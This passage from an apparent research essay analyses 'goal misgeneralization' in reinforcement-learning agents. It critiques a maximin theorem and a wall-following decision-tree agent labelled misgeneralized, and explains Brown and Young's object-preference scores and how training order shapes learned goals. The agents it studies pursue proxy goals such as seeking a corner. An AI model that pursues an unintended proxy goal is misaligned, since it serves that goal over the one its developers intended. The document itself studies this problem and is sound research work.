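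Suppose a mouse always reaches the corner by keeping a wall on its left. If a researcher rearranges the walls and the mouse goes in circles, it had learned a shortcut for moving around. If it finds a new route to the corner, "go to the corner" better describes what it learned. Moving only the cheese may not distinguish these two possibilities, because the mouse could still arrive in the corner in either case.

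Calling a failure "goal misgeneralization" is therefore a stronger claim than calling it a "shortcut". It implies that the agent can overcome new obstacles while pursuing the wrong goal. Two published results are labeled goal misgeneralization without evidence that the agent can do this.

### A maximin theorem without a proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied maximin, the rule that favours the policy with the highest worst-case return. The title of their theorem refers to susceptibility to goal misgeneralization, but its conclusion concerns only the return for the true goal.

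In the theorem, the adversary chooses the levels where even a perfect agent gets the lowest return. Call that return m. For any level θ, let c(θ, m) be the lowest return of at least m that a policy can get on that level. By the theorem, at least one maximin policy has an average return in deployment equal to the average of c(θ, m).

The proof constructs this policy. On the adversary's levels, the policy gets m, the best possible return. On every other level, it gets only c(θ, m), even if a much higher return is possible. Its worst-case return is still m, and no policy can have a better worst case because none can beat m on the adversary's levels.

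If even one possible maze has the cheese sealed off, then m is 0, and maximin ranks a mouse that gets 0 in every maze as equal to a perfect one. That mouse might run to the corner, but it might equally well push against a wall. By contrast, the 2025 theorem about average return identifies a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment.

The title is still correct for these mazes, because the tie also includes a mouse that always seeks the corner. The theorem's conclusion leaves out this last step, and the same reasoning also allows every kind of incompetence.

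In these experiments, cheese is worth at least 0.88 whenever the mouse reaches it. Without the unsolvable mazes, an exact maximin mouse would therefore have to average at least 0.88 in every maze, which would rule out the corner-seeking mouse. So the weakness in this example comes from solvability, which capability language already describes well.

### Mice that could not do anything

The researchers tested the same idea in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests. They changed robust PLR and two versions of ACCEL to select levels where the agent's average return was lowest, instead of levels with the highest estimated regret.

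The selection worked as intended, and the buffers quickly filled with levels where the agent earned nothing. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable under most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the ordinary generated levels. The unsolvable share of the buffer fell to around 50% as distinguishing levels, which are less often unsolvable, became more common in the mixture.

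The trained agents did badly on both new and ordinary levels. The researchers suspected that the agents had hardly ever received a reward and so had nothing to learn from. They wrote that the methods had failed to prevent goal misgeneralization, and also that the agents did not behave capably on any level.

The second description is more accurate. In ordinary levels of Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the corner, so a mouse that cannot get the cheese there cannot reach the corner either. These mice belong in the table's bottom row. A researcher who looked only at the new levels could easily have grouped them with the mice that had learned the wrong goal.

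### An agent that followed the wall

The other case comes from Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026). The case largely repeats one in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024). Both works present SYMPOL, a method that trains a policy in the form of a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can read.

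The agent was trained in DistShift, a small grid where it has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. During training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved this environment consistently.

The agent's decision tree showed that it had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. It had also learned to avoid stepping into lava, but not how to go around it. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural networks trained in the same environment failed in the same way.

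The thesis calls this goal misgeneralization, which it defines as learning robust skills but following unintended goals. However, the agent's skills were not robust. It had practised on a single layout and could not cope when the layout changed. An agent that avoided the lava in its new position and went to the empty top-right corner would have been a much clearer example.

Any fixed behaviour can be described as successful pursuit of some goal, so such a description isn't enough to justify the label. The wall-following agent could have the goal of keeping an empty square on its left, but an agent that pushed against a wall could equally have the goal of pushing against walls, and there would be no capability failures left. The definition by Langosco and colleagues avoids this by comparing pursuit of a goal with the rival explanation that the agent is following a simple rule, which for the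 wall-following agent can be read from the tree.

The case study is still useful because a person could see from the tree that the agent had not learned the task, before anyone tested it on a new layout. Marton then retrained the agent with the goal and lava in random positions, and the new tree let it recognize the goal and walk to it. This result shows that varied training helped, but not whether it corrected a goal or taught a skill. As in the exchange between Kirk, Krueger and their readers, part of the disagreement is about where to draw the line between a wrong goal and a missing skill.

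### Scores that predict an agent's choices

Researchers can also judge a description of an agent's goals by how well it predicts behaviour, as Brown and Young did with their object scores. They trained 12 agents in 8-by-8 mazes, each to find one object. They then trained copies of these agents to find a second object, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

For testing, the researchers combined four colours and six shapes into 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training. This made 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and they recorded which object it reached first.

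The scores follow the Elo system from chess. A difference of 200 points means the agent is expected to choose the higher-scoring object about 76% of the time. When fitted to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

That figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had also trained with a second object that earned nothing. It leaves out pairs where an agent's preference differed by less than 10 percentage points, which were nearly ties. Guessing would have been right about half the time. The agents' preferences were therefore consistent, but it is less clear what to call them, because a list of 24 scores can predict choices well without showing whether an agent was seeking diamonds, blue things or something that both share.

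### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training survived the second. One agent learned first to find a blue diamond and then to find a cross of another colour. It came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The same pattern appeared across the two-stage agents.

When the two objects shared a feature, the first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. An agent that had learned to find a red diamond and then trained on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already do fairly well by going to red things, so the second stage taught it less about the shape.

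Brown and Young built a mathematical model of this process. In a simplified version, every feature starts with a value of 0, and an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values. Training on an object raises both feature values equally until their sum reaches a target, here 2.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
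| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After the first stage in the middle row, red and diamond are each worth 1. A red cross is then worth 1, which is 1 short of the target, so red and cross each gain 0.5. The agent now values a red diamond at 2.5 and a red cross at 2, even though it trained on the red cross last.

Reversing the order swaps the values of diamond and cross. If the two objects share no feature, the order makes no difference in this calculation, because the second stage starts from 0 on both of its features. In the experiments, order likewise often had a strong effect when the objects shared a feature, and no strong effect otherwise.

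Training order explained only a small part of the overall differences between agents. Whether an agent had ever trained on diamonds was much more useful for predicting its choices than when it had done so. The full model's average error, the distance between predicted and actual choices, was 0.151. The error was 0.153 for a version given both training objects but not their order, and 0.204 for a version given only the last object.

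### Why the order matters for a curriculum

A curriculum controls the order of training as well as its content. In the same simplified calculation, with "cheese" and "corner" as two features, that order could affect what the mouse learns to value. If the mouse first trains with the cheese in the corner, each feature gets a value of 1. When the cheese later moves elsewhere, the cheese's value rises to 2 and the corner's stays at 1. If the mouse instead starts with the cheese away from the corner, cheese alone reaches 2. Later training with the cheese in the corner adds nothing, so the mouse never comes to value the corner.

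Real training is unlikely to be this simple. In Brown and Young's full model, an object that earns nothing can lose value when it appears beside the goal, so an empty corner might gradually become less attractive. Even so, the example is a reason to show a mouse some distinguishing levels early. Regret-based methods tend to single out these levels only after the mouse does well on the ordinary ones, because until then its regret is high almost everywhere.

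The minimax-regret guarantee concerns the finished policy, so it does not depend on training order. Order can still affect whether training produces such a policy, as well as habits that add almost no regret and behaviour on levels the guarantee does not cover.

Brown and Young's tests fall into that last category. The training mazes lacked the extra object, so each contained only one thing to find. An agent that always took the shortest route to it would have had no regret, whichever object it would choose from a pair. A regret guarantee over those mazes therefore wouldn't determine which object the agent chose in any of the 276 tests. To determine that, a developer would have to include two-object mazes in training and reward the agent for reaching the right object.

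In these experiments, Brown and Young changed the rewarded object between stages, whereas a UED curriculum changes the levels and keeps the reward rule the same. They also used only one learning algorithm. A more direct experiment would give two groups of mice the same mazes in opposite orders, with the cheese as the only reward throughout, and count how often each group visited the empty corner.
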